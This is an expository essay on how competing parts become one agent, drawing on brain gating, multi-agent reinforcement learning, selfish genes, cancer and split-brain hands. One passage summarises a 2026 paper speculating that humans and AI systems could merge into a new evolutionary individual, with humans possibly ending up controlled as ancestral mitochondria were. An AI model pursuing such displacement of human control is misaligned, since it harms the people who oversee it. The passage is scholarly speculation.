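### Gates in the basal ganglia

The brain still has to turn the strongest drive into a movement. Many neuroscientists think the basal ganglia do this through the contest of bids that Sotala describes. The contest works by opening and closing gates.

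1. Systems in many parts of the brain send bids for different actions to the striatum, where signals enter the basal ganglia.
2. Neurons at the exit of the basal ganglia fire all the time, and this standing inhibition holds back every action.
3. A strong bid leads neurons in the striatum to silence the exit neurons for one action, which releases it.
4. A parallel route excites the exit neurons more widely, which holds the other actions back more firmly.

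Suppose that every gate starts with an inhibition of 4 and opens when this falls to 0 or below. The bids are 6 for eating, 4 for drinking and 1 for grooming. Each bid lowers the inhibition on its own gate by its full strength and raises the inhibition on each of the others by a fifth of its strength. The gate for eating ends at 4 − 6 + 1 = −1 and opens. The gate for drinking ends at 4 − 4 + 1.4 = 1.4 and the one for grooming at 4 − 1 + 2 = 5, so both stay shut. If the bids did not raise the inhibition on other gates, the gate for drinking would have reached 0 and opened too, and the animal would have tried to eat and drink at once.

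Standing inhibition gives the animal a safe default, since a weak or stray signal doesn't trigger an action. Some earlier process has to put hunger and thirst on a common scale, because the gates don't set the size of the bids, such as a 6 for food and a 4 for water.

This account is compatible with the recordings from thirsty mice. Activity in some regions, including part of the striatum, predicted the next choice, and the brain's state before the odour influenced how activity developed afterwards. The slow-moving state may therefore bias the bids while the basal ganglia release the lick, but the recordings don't establish this.

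### Dividing a limited supply

The mouse has to lick one spout or the other, but a brain can divide some of the resources its parts compete for. In *Resource Allocation in the Brain*, Alonso, Brocas and Carrillo (2011) worked out how a coordinator should cap the resources that competing brain systems receive. In their model, three systems share a fixed supply of oxygen and glucose. The coordinator knows how much the system that moves the body needs, but not how much the other two need for mental tasks such as recognising a face or following speech. Each system's loss grows with the square of the gap between what it needs and what it gets, and the coordinator tries to keep the total loss small.

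If the coordinator knew every need and the systems were equally important, it would spread the shortage evenly. With 12 units to share and three systems that each need 6, each would get 4. But under this rule, a system can get more by overstating its need. If one system requests 9 and the other two request 6 each, the requests exceed the supply by 9, so the coordinator gives each system 3 less than it requested. The system that overstated its need gets the 6 it needs, and the other two get 3 each.

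Alonso and colleagues looked for the best efficient rule under which no system can gain by misreporting its needs. The rule they found gives each mental system whatever it requests, up to a cap. Misreporting doesn't help because a system that needs less than its cap gets everything it needs, and one that needs more gains nothing by asking for more. Each system also has a guaranteed minimum, and its cap rises above this only if the other system leaves some of its share unused.

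In one example, the systems are equally important, each mental system's need is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and the motor system could use the whole supply. The guaranteed minimum is then 0.2. If one mental system requests a smaller amount θ, the other's cap is (1 − 2θ)/3, so a request of 0.1 raises the other's cap to about 0.27. The expected loss is about 20 per cent greater than if the coordinator knew every need, compared with about 60 per cent greater under a simpler rule that always serves the systems in a fixed order.

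In the model, groups of neurons might exaggerate, but they don't have to send messages or form plans. The coordinator can supply each system at a steady rate for as long as the system uses what it gets. When one system stops, the coordinator redirects that system's supply to the others. Each system only has to keep consuming until its task is done, and it doesn't need any information about its rivals or even its own total need.

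The model predicts that people doing two mental tasks at once will do an easy one perfectly and a hard one badly, whereas a fully informed coordinator would give each slightly less than it needs. It also predicts that performance will suffer for a while after the hard task becomes easy and the easy one hard, because the coordinator raises the cap on a system that needed a lot last time, predicting that it will need a lot again. Both predictions fit experiments, but the experiments came first, and lingering activity in the system that needed more before the switch could cause the same delay without any calculation about needs.

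The coordinator is less certain. Parts of the prefrontal cortex are active when people do two tasks together, which suggests that these regions help coordinate the tasks. This activity doesn't show that the regions distribute glucose, and Alonso and colleagues acknowledge that the link to the blood supply is a hypothesis. They also say that the scarce resource might be attention, in which case most of the argument would still hold.

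### Learners that wait for ever

Engineers face the same problem when they build one learner out of several. In 2003, Stuart Russell and Andrew Zimdars proposed Q-decomposition, in which each subagent has its own reward and learns separately. For every action, the subagent reports a Q-value, its estimate of the total reward it will receive if the whole agent takes that action now and then continues acting. A discount factor makes later rewards count for less. A central arbiter adds up the reports and takes the action with the highest total. In the notation of *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the total for action *a* in state *s* is *Q*<sub>Σ</sub>(*s*, *a*) = Σ*Q<sub>i</sub>*(*s*, *a*). The four networks that Dulberg and colleagues trained chose most of their moves using this kind of sum.

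The method can go badly wrong if the subagents make a wrong assumption about how the agent will act after the current step. For example, an agent might have two subagents, A and B. Going left gives A a reward of 1, going right gives B a reward of 1, and going up gives each 0.6. Any of these moves ends the task. Waiting gives no reward and leaves all three moves available, and the discount factor is 0.9.

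Suppose each subagent assumes that it will control all later choices. A expects the agent to go left after one wait, which is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 to A now. B expects the agent to go right, which is also worth 0.9 to B. Waiting therefore scores 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8.

| Action | Total if each subagent expects to control later choices | Total if each expects the agent to go up next |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 + 0 = 1 | 1 + 0 = 1 |
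| Right | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Up | 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 | 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 |
| Wait | 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8 | 0.54 + 0.54 = 1.08 |

The arbiter chooses to wait. At the next step nothing has changed, so it waits again, and this repeats forever. Each subagent's forecast would be correct if that subagent were in charge, but the two forecasts can't both come true.

The subagents can fix this by evaluating the policy that the agent actually follows. If the agent always waits, each subagent learns that waiting leads only to more waiting and is worth 0. Going up then has the highest total, 1.2. Once the agent goes up, waiting for one step becomes worth 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 to each subagent, or 1.08 in total. That is still less than 1.2, so the agent keeps going up.

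Q-learning, a standard learning method, updates a subagent's estimates as if the agent's next action will be the best one for that subagent. Sarsa, another standard method, uses the action the agent takes next. Russell and Zimdars showed that summing the subagents' estimates leads to the best policy for the whole agent when they learn with Sarsa, but can lead to a worse one when each learns separately with Q-learning.

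In *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*, Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017) call this kind of trap an "attractor". It occurs when the future rewards that the subagents separately expect add up to more than any available action can deliver. In one example, an agent stands against a wall with three pieces of fruit around it, and each step towards one piece takes it further from the other two. If the discount factor is above 0.5, the agent pushes against the wall forever.

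They compare this with Buridan's ass but note that randomness doesn't help here. Noise lets the mouse choose because food and water are equally attractive, so any small nudge is enough to decide between them. The learner has mistakenly calculated that waiting is worth 1.8 and going up only 1.2, and breaking ties at random won't correct that error because the two values aren't tied.

A lower discount factor can help. In the example with A and B, waiting scores twice the discount factor, so the agent goes up if the factor is below 0.6. But such an agent gives little weight to distant rewards. Laroche and colleagues tested the effect of the discount factor in a simple version of Pac-Man, with 75 places where fruit might appear, one subagent for each place, and two ghosts to avoid. When the subagents assumed that they would control later choices and the discount factor was 0.9, the player went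 to the middle of the maze and stayed there until a ghost came close. With a factor of 0.4, it played almost perfectly. It also played almost perfectly with a factor of 0.9 when the subagents evaluated the policy actually followed. When the researchers added random errors to the rewards, these subagents did better than those with the lower factor, even when the variance of the errors was a hundred times larger, because the subagents with the lower factor could no longer detect distant fruit.

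They also tried subagents that assumed all later moves would be random. This avoids the waiting trap but makes an agent too timid. It would refuse to cross a bridge, for example, because an agent moving at random would probably fall off.

Evaluating the real policy also has a drawback, because a subagent may need to know about everything that affects the other subagents to predict what the whole agent will do next. Laroche and colleagues proved that the method finds the best policy if every subagent sees the full situation. But one reason to use separate subagents is that each can ignore most of the situation, and the guarantee doesn't hold when they do. In their experiments, the learners settled on a stable policy even without the guarantee.

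### Winner-take-all, sums and turns

These systems settle conflicts between drives in three basic ways. They can follow the strongest drive, pick the action with the highest total value across all the drives, or follow different drives at different times.

Winner-take-all selection is quick and needs little communication. *The Long-Term Efficacy of "Social Buffering" in Artificial Social Agents* (Khan and Cañamero, 2022) uses it in simulated animals that need food and company. The strength of each motive is *d* + *dS*, where *d* is the shortage and *S* is the strength of a relevant cue, such as food in view, and the animal acts on the stronger motive. Suppose an animal has an energy shortage of 0.4 and no food in sight (*S* = 0), and a social shortage of 0.3 and a companion nearby (*S* = 1). Its hunger scores 0.4 and its loneliness 0.6, so it seeks company. This makes sense if the opportunity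 will soon pass, but in this simulation an animal can die only from lack of energy.

Because only the winning drive determines the action, this method also misses compromises. In the example with A and B, the agent would go left or right, for a total of 1, and never up, for 1.2. The method can also waste a lot of effort when two needs are nearly equal. Suppose food and water are ten steps apart and an animal wants 20 mouthfuls of each. If it always serves the larger need, it may cross over after every mouthful, which takes 39 crossings and 390 steps. Eating all the food before drinking takes ten steps. Mutual inhibition prevents this switching by favouring whichever drive is already in control, but it also slows the response when the other need grows.

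Summation finds compromises only if the numbers are comparable. Ecoffet and Lehman (2020) ran into this problem in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* when they tried to train agents to follow several moral theories at once. If one theory measures value in units a million times smaller than another's, its numbers are a million times larger and determine every choice. The same would happen to A and B if B's rewards were multiplied by 100. Going right would score 100 and going up 60.6, although B's preferences would be the same.

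Ecoffet and Lehman tested dividing each theory's values by how much those values typically vary from one action to another. This removes the effect of the units, but it gives a subagent with trivial concerns as much long-run influence as one with vital concerns, so a mild taste for salt could count for as much as thirst. Voting avoids the need for a common scale, but it is subject to Arrow's theorem on the limits of voting rules, and they found that it can make a compromise impossible to choose.

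A plain sum also fails when one goal should always come first. For a delivery robot, no number of quick deliveries should outweigh hitting a person, but with ordinary rewards a large enough number will. *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition* transforms the subtasks before adding them, so that the sum preserves their order of priority.

Taking turns works well when each drive can wait. Suppose going left no longer ends the task, so the agent can go left now and right at the next step. The total is then 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9, much better than the compromise. An arbiter that added up accurate long-term values would produce this turn-taking without a separate rule, since those values include later rewards. A fixed rota is simpler because it doesn't need forecasts of those rewards, but it gives turns to drives that don't need them and can interrupt a task just before it is rewarded.

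The mice combined two of these methods. At any moment a mouse acted on only one need, and over a session it alternated between needs at random intervals. In the landscape model, the share of time that a mouse spends on water is *a*/(*a* + *b*), where *a* is the rate of switching from food to water and *b* is the rate of switching back. If thirst makes *a* three times as large as *b*, the mouse spends three quarters of its time on water. It never has to compare the two needs directly, but it will sometimes keep eating when it is more thirsty than hungry. This does little harm when the next drop of water is seconds away. A delay would do far more harm if the mouse needed to escape from an owl, so an animal that alternates between needs must also have a way for an urgent drive to interrupt, as pain does when it stops a mouse from eating.

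## How do genes and cells with separate interests form one organism?

Although hunger and thirst compete inside a mouse, the circuits behind them live or die together. But some of the mouse's genes can leave more copies of themselves in ways that harm the mouse, because its genes do not all reach the next generation by the same route.

Biologists describe such genes as having different interests, where a gene's interest is whatever would raise its fitness. This is shorthand. A gene isn't a subagent, because it can't find another way to reach an outcome when something blocks the first. But selection keeps the variants that leave more copies, so after many generations a gene's effects can look goal-directed.

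### Different routes to the next generation

In a lineage that reproduces without sex, genes are passed on together, so a gene that spreads by harming the lineage eventually dies out with it. Sex moves genes into new lineages, so a harmful gene can outlast the lineage it damaged. Ågren and Clark (2018), in *Selfish genetic elements*, review the many kinds of gene that spread at the expense of the rest of the genome, and report that these genes generally need sex and outbreeding to spread.

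Most animals have two copies of each chromosome, one from each parent. Meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, normally gives each copy an even chance of being passed on. In meiotic drive, a gene gets into more than half of a carrier's eggs or sperm. The best-known case is the *t* haplotype, a variant of a large part of mouse chromosome 17. *Mate choice for genetic compatibility in the house mouse* reports that male carriers mated with normal females passed the *t* haplotype to 89.7 per cent of 175 offspring. Female carriers mated with normal males passed it to 51.8 per cent of 203, which is consistent with an even chance.

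The *t* haplotype works as a poison with an antidote, according to *Bypassing Mendel's First Law*. Several of its genes together upset the swimming of sperm, and another gene protects the sperm that carry it. A male carrier produces equal numbers of both kinds, but the sperm without the *t* haplotype thrash about vigorously and make little progress towards the egg. (The bias therefore arises after meiosis, and counts as meiotic drive only in the broad sense.)

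A gene's interests can also depend on which parent it came from. Suppose a pup can leave one more descendant by taking extra food from its mother, but a half-sibling with a different father then leaves three fewer. A gene the pup got from its mother has an even chance of being in the half-sibling too, so on average it loses 1.5 descendants for every one it gains. A gene from the pup's father is not in the half-sibling, so it loses nothing.

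This may explain parental imprinting, in which chemical marks silence the copy of a gene that came from one parent. In mice, only the father's copy of the *Igf2* gene is active, and it produces a protein that makes the pup grow. Only the mother's copy of *Igf2r* is active, and its product binds that protein and slows growth. Pups are unusually small if researchers disable *Igf2*, unusually large if they disable *Igf2r*, and of normal size if both genes are missing. The two genes have opposite effects on growth, but this doesn't prove that conflict between parents produced the imprinting. Ågren and Clark point out that a gene can become imprinted simply by moving next to other imprinted genes.

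Mitochondria, the structures that supply cells with energy, have their own genes, which offspring usually inherit only from their mothers. Most flowering plants produce both seeds and pollen, but the pollen usually doesn't pass on mitochondria. A mitochondrial mutation that stops a plant from making pollen can therefore spread if the plant makes more seeds instead. In many species where this has happened, genes in the nucleus have evolved to restore pollen production.

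Mitochondrial genes can also harm males even when the harm doesn't help the genes spread. Sons don't pass on mitochondria, so harm to them does little to stop a mitochondrial mutation from spreading. One of the *Filles du roi*, young women whom the French crown sent to Quebec in the seventeenth century, carried a mitochondrial mutation that causes an eye disease, mostly in men, and many of her descendants inherited it.

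### How common can a lethal gene become?

An embryo with two copies of the usual form of the *t* haplotype dies. When the haplotype is rare, few embryos die this way, because carriers seldom mate with each other. If male carriers transmit it with probability *k* and female carriers with probability ½, the proportion of carriers then grows by a factor of *k* + ½ each generation. With *k* = 0.95, it grows by 45 per cent a generation.

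Deaths slow the increase as carriers become common. Let *p* be the proportion of adults that carry one copy. The haplotype is then in ½*p* of the eggs and *kp* of the sperm that fertilise them, so a proportion ½*kp*² of embryos get two copies and die. Among the survivors, the proportion of carriers is

*p*′ = [½*p*(1 − *kp*) + *kp*(1 − ½*p*)] / (1 − ½*kp*²).

The numerator counts embryos that got the haplotype from only the mother or only the father. Setting *p*′ equal to *p* gives (1 − *p*)² = (1 − *k*)/*k*. Each carrier has one copy of the haplotype and one normal chromosome, so the equilibrium frequency of the haplotype is half of *p*:

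*q* = ½ − ½√((1 − *k*)/*k*).

Bateman (1960) sets out this calculation in *High frequency of a lethal gene (te) in a laboratory stock* and credits the result to earlier work by Bruck.

| Transmission by male carriers (*k*) | Frequency of the gene (*q*) | Adults that carry it | Embryos that die |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.90 | 0.333 | 67% | 20% |
| 0.95 | 0.385 | 77% | 28% |
| 1.00 | 0.500 | 100% | 50% |

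At *k* = 0.95, about 282 of every 1,000 embryos get two copies and die, 553 get one and 165 get none. Carriers make up 553 of the 718 survivors, or 77 per cent, the same share as in the previous generation. A gene that benefits no mouse, and would disappear under fair transmission, can thus be present in three quarters of a population and kill more than a quarter of its embryos.

Bateman checked the equation against a laboratory stock in which 80 per cent of 264 mice were carriers. His test matings gave *k* = 0.87, which predicts only 62 per cent; a *k* of 0.96 would account for the 80 per cent. He concluded that the special strain used in the tests had made the drive look weaker than it was. When male carriers had mated with normal females from the stock itself, all 29 of the offspring he tested were carriers.

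In wild mice, by contrast, the haplotype is rarer than the equation predicts. Manser, Lindholm and colleagues (2011) report in *Polyandry and the Decrease of a Selfish Genetic Element* that its frequency in the wild is usually between 0.05 and 0.15, whereas the equation gives 0.33 for a typical *k* of 0.9. They studied mice that lived in a barn near Zurich and could come and go freely. In *Polyandry blocks gene drive in a wild house mouse population*, a later study of the same population, Manser, König and Lindholm (2020) found that only 11.8 per cent of 3,126 newborns were carriers, although the equation predicted about 66 per cent.

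The main reason seems to be that the females often mate with several males. Of 682 litters, 47 per cent had more than one father, and the researchers estimated that in 61 per cent of cases the mother had mated with more than one male. A male carrier disables about half of his sperm, and the other half also compete poorly with sperm from other males. In laboratory trials, carriers fathered only about 11 per cent of the offspring when they competed with normal males. Bateman's mice bred in pairs, so the carriers' sperm had no competition.

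According to the team's model, the haplotype will die out if females mate with more than one male in over 58 per cent of cases. The estimated rate is 61 per cent, just above this threshold, but the uncertainty in both figures is larger than the gap between them. Carriers also seem more likely to leave the barn, which could account for part of the decline. There is therefore better evidence that sperm competition makes the haplotype less common than that it will eliminate the haplotype.

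There is also no sign that multiple mating evolved as a defence. The researchers found almost no inherited variation in how often females mated with several males, and no evidence that females who did so had more young, though the study included too few matings between carriers to detect a modest benefit. Much of the mice's protection may come from a behaviour that evolved for other reasons.

### Fair meiosis and the parliament of genes

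Fair meiosis prevents most of the conflict. If every gene has an even chance of entering each egg or sperm, a gene can leave more copies only by helping the body have more offspring or by helping relatives that carry the same gene. Meiosis also exchanges pieces between paired chromosomes, which tends to break up harmful combinations of genes. This exchange could separate the *t* haplotype's poison from its antidote, and a chromosome with only the poison would disable the sperm that carry it. The *t* haplotype has lasted because four stretches of it are reversed, which prevents the exchange.

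Selection doesn't automatically favour fairness. A gene close to a driver on the same chromosome travels with it, so selection can favour a neighbour that makes the drive stronger. Genes on other chromosomes get no such benefit, and they are passed on less often when the driver harms the body. In 1971, the biologist Egbert Leigh argued that these other genes would usually prevail because they are far more numerous. He compared them to a parliament in which a large majority has a common interest in stopping a small "cabal". Their number matters because a mutation in any of them might suppress the driver, and selection will favour one that does.

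Scott and West (2019), in *Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes*, worked out when suppression succeeds. They modelled a "distorter", a gene that gets into a larger share of offspring by shifting some trait away from the value that is best for the body. For example, a gene on the X chromosome may make a male father mostly daughters. Suppose that a distorter enters (1 + *b*)/2 of a carrier's offspring instead of half, and reduces the number of offspring from 1 to 1 − *c*. It spreads if *b*(1 − *c*) is greater than *c*, meaning that it gains more copies through biased transmission than it loses through harm to the body.

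Once every animal has the distorter, a suppressor that costs its carrier *s* will spread if *s* is less than the distorter's cost, *c*, because animals with the suppressor leave 1 − *s* offspring and the others leave 1 − *c*. In one of Scott and West's examples, a distorter of strength *d* has a transmission bias of *d* and a cost of *d*/2, and suppression costs 0.1. A distorter of strength 0.1 costs only 0.05, so the suppressor doesn't spread. A distorter of strength 0.6 costs 0.3 and spreads at first, because 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 is greater than 0.3. But animals with the suppressor then leave 0.9 offspring, compared with 0.7 for the others, so the suppressor spreads and the distorter loses its advantage and disappears.

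Weak distorters also tend to become stronger. In this example, a stronger variant always replaces a weaker one, up to the maximum strength of 1. A distorter that starts at 0.1 will therefore evolve past 0.2, where suppression becomes worthwhile. A distorter can escape suppression only if it would do less harm than the suppressor even at its greatest useful strength.

Suppressors take time to arise, so some distorters will be active at any time. If a fraction θ of the genes would gain from a distortion, and new distorters and suppressors arise at the same rate per gene, the average distortion is about *d*θ/(1 − θ), where *d* is the strength of a distorter. Scott and West estimate that about 4 per cent of a woman's genes would gain from a bias towards daughters. Distorters of strength 0.6 would then produce an average distortion of 0.6 × 0.04/0.96 = 0.025. Genome size doesn't affect this average,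 because a larger genome produces proportionally more of both distorters and suppressors.

Fruit flies provide good evidence for this account. In *Drosophila simulans*, a gene called *Nmy* silences a sex-ratio distorter by destroying its RNA messages, which probably reduces the fly's fitness very little. Biologists have found suppressors in most species that have a driving X chromosome. Crosses between species can reveal distorters whose effects are hidden in both species, because some offspring inherit a distorter without its suppressor. A suppressor of another sex-ratio distorter spread through a population in only about five generations.

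The model doesn't cover the *t* haplotype, which gains by disabling rival sperm, without needing to change any trait of the mouse. Scott and West leave out such drivers because the harm they do to the body is bad for every gene, including the driver, so the whole genome would benefit from reducing that harm. But mice could evolve to tolerate the drive better without stopping it. The *t* haplotype has probably existed for at least 1.5 million years, yet suppressors still appear to be rare in wild mice. Manser and colleagues suggest that multiple mating kept the haplotype so uncommon that suppressors had little advantage. The parliament of genes therefore explains well why most traits serve the whole body, but it doesn't guarantee that every driver will be suppressed, and an unopposed driver could in theory cause a species to go extinct.

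### Keeping cells in line

Cells raise a similar problem, because each one could leave more copies of its genes in the short run by dividing as fast as possible. Animals mostly avoid this because each body grows from a single fertilised egg. The body's cells therefore have the same genes, apart from new mutations, so a gene in a liver cell also has copies in the ovaries or testes. That gene leaves more descendants if the liver works and the animal breeds than if the liver cell multiplies.

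The slime mould *Dictyostelium* forms a multicellular body without growing from a single cell. It lives as separate cells, which crawl together when food runs out. About a fifth of them die to form a stalk, which lifts the others up to spread as spores. Because the body forms this way, unrelated strains can join the same stalk, and some contribute less than their share of the cells that die.

Starting from one cell also exposes selfish mutations to selection. A mutant cell can do well in a body where most other cells cooperate. But if the mutation gets into an egg or sperm, every cell of the offspring will have it, and the offspring will probably do badly. Early in life, many animals set aside the cells that will become eggs or sperm, so a mutation elsewhere in the body can't reach the next generation.

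Mutations still arise during an animal's life, and one that gives a cell even a small advantage can cause harm. In a healthy adult tissue, about half of all new cells go on dividing, so the number of dividing cells stays constant. If a mutation raises this share to 51 per cent, the number of dividing mutant cells is multiplied by 2 × 0.51 = 1.02 on average in each round of division. After 1,000 rounds, one mutant cell would have about 400 million dividing descendants on average.

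The body therefore has to police its cells. Cells normally divide only when the tissue around them signals them to, so the tissue helps determine where growth happens. Cells with damaged DNA often stop dividing or destroy themselves, and the immune system kills many that don't.

Cancer is a breakdown of this arrangement. A line of cells stops responding to the signals, and selection within the body then favours the cells among them that divide fastest, resist self-destruction and avoid the immune system. The individual cells may work very well, but the body has lost the coordination between them. The cancer may kill the body it depends on, but this doesn't prevent the selection, which acts only on how well cells survive and divide in the present.

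An ordinary cancer dies with its host, so each new cancer has to evolve its adaptations from scratch. The *t* haplotype is passed on in sperm and has had more than a million years to accumulate them. A few cancers can also spread between animals. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026) describes examples in dogs, Tasmanian devils and shellfish. The cells of these cancers, which were originally part of an animal, now evolve as parasites.

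### How separate organisms become one

Several times in the history of life, things that once reproduced separately have become parts of a new individual. Biologists call this a major transition in individuality. Genes joined to form chromosomes, single cells gave rise to animals and plants, and some insects formed societies. In each case, the parts lost much of their independence and came to depend on the whole to reproduce.

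David Queller, an evolutionary biologist, distinguishes two kinds of transition in which separate organisms become one. In a fraternal transition, the parts are relatives, like the cells of a body. They already share most of their interests, and the difficulty is evolving a life cycle in which the group reproduces as a whole. In an egalitarian transition, the partners are unrelated. Mitochondria, for example, descend from bacteria that joined with another microbe, and the two had to evolve to be inherited together. Their inheritance still differs in plants, where mitochondria usually pass to offspring through the ovule but not through pollen, which is why they can stop a plant from making pollen.

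Rainey proposes the term "autogenic" for transitions that begin with something a lineage has itself produced. His clearest biological evidence comes from experiments with bacteria that form floating mats. The cells produce a glue that holds the mat at the surface, where there is more oxygen. Mutants that make no glue get the oxygen without contributing, and can eventually cause the mat to collapse. But they can also swim away and start new mats. When mats had to found other mats to survive, selection on whole mats turned this conflict into a division of labour, in which the mutants came to serve much the same purpose as eggs and sperm.

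Rainey and Michael Hochberg asked in 2025 whether humans and AI could become a new evolutionary individual, and Rainey's 2026 paper describes three routes. AI systems might persist without reproducing and influence which people have children. They might copy themselves, evolve, and form partnerships with people, as the ancestors of mitochondria did with their hosts. Or each child might receive an AI system derived from the one its parents used, so that people and their AI systems reproduced together. Only the second and third routes could produce a new individual, because in the first the combination of human and AI doesn't reproduce.

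He calls this analysis speculative. In the third route, selection could act on families and their AI systems only if differences between the systems lasted for several human generations, but developers replace their models far more often than that. His other example, a business whose routines are stored in an AI system and copied into new businesses, avoids this problem because businesses can multiply much faster than families. Rainey also warns that the partner that starts a transition may not end up in control. The ancestors of mitochondria lost most of their genes and came under the control of the nucleus, and humans could end up in a similar position.

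### When does a collection count as one organism?

Queller and Joan Strassmann proposed in 2009 that an organism is a unit whose parts cooperate a great deal and have very little actual conflict. A heap of stones doesn't qualify because the stones don't cooperate, even though they have no conflict. Because the definition counts only actual conflict, parts with different interests can still form an organism if something stops them from acting on those differences.

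The philosopher Samir Okasha argues in *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018) that biologists are entitled to treat an evolved thing as an agent with a goal only if it has unity of purpose. Its evolved traits must all contribute to one overall goal, usually the survival and reproduction of the whole. This test depends on what the traits evolved to do, whereas Queller and Strassmann's depends on how the parts behave.

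A honeybee colony is a good case for comparing them. Tens of thousands of workers cooperate to collect food, guard the nest and raise the queen's young. But workers can also lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males. In the sense relevant to selection, a worker shares ½ of her genes with her own son and only ¼ with her brother, the queen's son. Other things being equal, she would leave more copies of her genes by raising her own sons than by raising brothers.

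The other workers have different interests. If the queen has mated with *n* males, a worker's average relatedness to another worker's son is 1/8 + 1/(4*n*). With ten mates this is 0.15, which is less than her relatedness of 0.25 to a brother. Selection therefore favours workers that destroy one another's eggs, and Francis Ratnieks and Kirk Visscher showed in 1989 that honeybee workers do this. Only about one male in a thousand is a worker's son. As in the parliament of genes, a majority with a common interest suppresses the few that would gain by acting against it.

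The colony therefore has a lot of potential conflict but very little actual conflict, so it passes Queller and Strassmann's test. It does slightly less well on Okasha's, because a worker who lays eggs serves her own reproduction and not the colony's. But unity of purpose has to be a matter of degree if anything is to have it. A mouse with the *t* haplotype isn't perfectly unified either, and nobody doubts that it is an organism.

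The two tests differ more over bumblebees. A bumblebee queen usually mates only once, so *n* = 1, and a worker is related to another worker's son by 3/8 but to a brother by only 1/4. The workers as a group would therefore do better to raise one another's sons than the queen's. They cooperate for most of the season anyway. Towards the end of the season, many workers of the common buff-tailed bumblebee start to lay eggs, the queen and workers eat each other's eggs, and the workers sometimes kill the queen.

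The colony is close to being an organism in early summer by Queller and Strassmann's test, and has stopped being one by the end of the season, although many of its members are the same. It was never fully unified by Okasha's test, because the workers were able to compete with the queen even while they were helping her. Queller and Strassmann's test is the better guide to how the colony is behaving now, and Okasha's is the better guide to what it may do when the restraints on its members weaken.

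## When and why do goal conflicts go uncoordinated?

The parts of an agent can have an uncoordinated conflict even when their interests aren't opposed. After some brain injuries, one of a patient's hands dresses him while the other undresses him, although both belong to one body that reproduces as a whole. Bumblebee workers, by contrast, do have opposed interests, and fight their queen because they can leave more descendants by doing so.

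Arbitration can fail because the parts can't communicate, no drive wins for long, preferences change over time, a part learns to exploit the arbitration, or the conflict is too rare for a response to have developed. There is clinical or experimental evidence for the first three causes, but the last two are still mostly conjecture.

### Hands that undo each other's work

The corpus callosum is a thick band of fibres that joins the brain's two hemispheres, each of which mainly controls the opposite hand. Surgeons sometimes cut the band to relieve severe epilepsy, and strokes and tumours can damage it. In a few patients, the hands then act against each other. Neurologists call this diagonistic dyspraxia and class it as a form of "alien hand", in which a hand makes seemingly purposeful movements that its owner didn't intend.

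*Alien Hand, Restless Brain* (Ridley, Beltramone and colleagues, 2016) describes a man, AM, who was born without a corpus callosum but had no conflict between his hands until his mid-forties. A month after a prolonged epileptic seizure, his right hand began to pull off the trousers that his left hand was putting on, sometimes several times in a row. When he meant to turn his car right, the same hand turned the wheel left. The conflicts faded over two years.

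The team scanned AM's brain at rest while the conflicts were frequent and again after they had stopped, and compared him with 16 healthy men. They measured how closely activity in different regions rose and fell together. In the first scan, the correlation between the upper frontal regions of the two hemispheres was 0.41, against an average of 0.91 in the healthy men. Thirteen frontal links were abnormally weak, some between the hemispheres and some within the right one. In the second scan, none of these links was significantly weak. The timing fits a failure of communication, but this is one patient, and the seizure might have caused the weak links and the conflicts separately.

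Opposing actions can also alternate. *Simultaneously Cooperative, but Serially Antagonistic* (Hirayama, Tachibana and colleagues, 2008) describes a man with partial damage to the corpus callosum whose hands worked together to carry out a requested action. His left hand then began to undo the result, with help from the right, and once they had undone it, the original action started again. This continued until someone restrained him. It happened only when he was following an instruction or imitating somebody, never when he acted of his own accord.

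Experiments confirm that the hemispheres need these fibres to share information. Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025, *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*) touched blindfolded patients on a finger and asked them to indicate the same spot on the same hand or the other. A woman whose surgeons had cut the whole corpus callosum was right all 26 times on the same hand, but only 4 times out of 30 on the other. A man who still had about a centimetre of it made no mistakes on either. His brain had had about six years to reorganise, so that much might not have been enough soon after surgery. The team did not look for conflicts between the hands.

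Missing communication can't be the whole cause, because most people with such damage never develop an alien hand. *Alien Hand* (Mark, 2025) cites one hospital where 5 of 157 patients with strokes in the corpus callosum developed one, and a group of 15 surgical patients in which 3 had a lasting form. All three were left-handed and had some language in both hemispheres. The disorder usually appears days or weeks after an injury and fades within a year, which suggests that slow changes in the recovering brain help produce it.

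Epilepsy does not fully explain diagonistic dyspraxia either. The paper that named the disorder, *Studies on the Corpus Callosum* (1945), attributed one of its two cases largely to "psychobiological factors" and the other probably to epilepsy. But *Interlimb Transfer of Reach Adaptation Does Not Require an Intact Corpus Callosum* describes a woman with no history of epilepsy who developed the disorder after a burst blood vessel damaged her corpus callosum. When she opened her wardrobe with one hand, the other hand shut it.

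Mark also doubts that the unruly hand is carrying out a rival plan. The hemisphere that controls it may be reacting by reflex to what the other hand does. If so, that hemisphere is a subsystem but not a subagent, and the patient has only one goal, which a malfunction is disrupting. Blocking the hand would help to tell which it is. If the hand found another way to get the trousers off, it would be pursuing a goal, whereas a reflex would repeat the same tug.

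### Contests without a lasting winner

Parts that communicate well can still fail to settle a conflict if which goal is stronger keeps changing. This happens easily when an animal wants something from a dangerous place. In the 1940s, the psychologist Neal Miller proposed that the urges to approach and to retreat both grow as the animal gets closer, but that the urge to retreat grows faster.

Suppose that a rat is *x* metres from food beside a threat, that its urge to approach is 10 − *x*, and that its urge to retreat is 14 − 3*x*. At two metres, both urges equal 8. At three metres, approach wins by 7 to 5, and at one metre, retreat wins by 11 to 9, so the rat hovers around two metres from the food. Noise can free a hungry and thirsty mouse because a small push away from its balance point tends to grow. It can't free the rat in the same way, because the rat returns to its balance point after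 a small push.

Real rats behave roughly like this. *The central amygdala modulates distinctive conflict-like behaviors in a naturalistic foraging task* describes one test in which, to reach food, rats had to cross a grid that might be electrified. Some stretched towards the grid, or touched it and then gave up the approach. Counting approaches would miss much of this conflict, because hesitant movements like these often count as approaches.

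But hesitation can be useful, because a rat that touches the grid may learn whether the current is on. The conflict is uncoordinated only if the rat keeps going back and forth after it has nothing more to learn.

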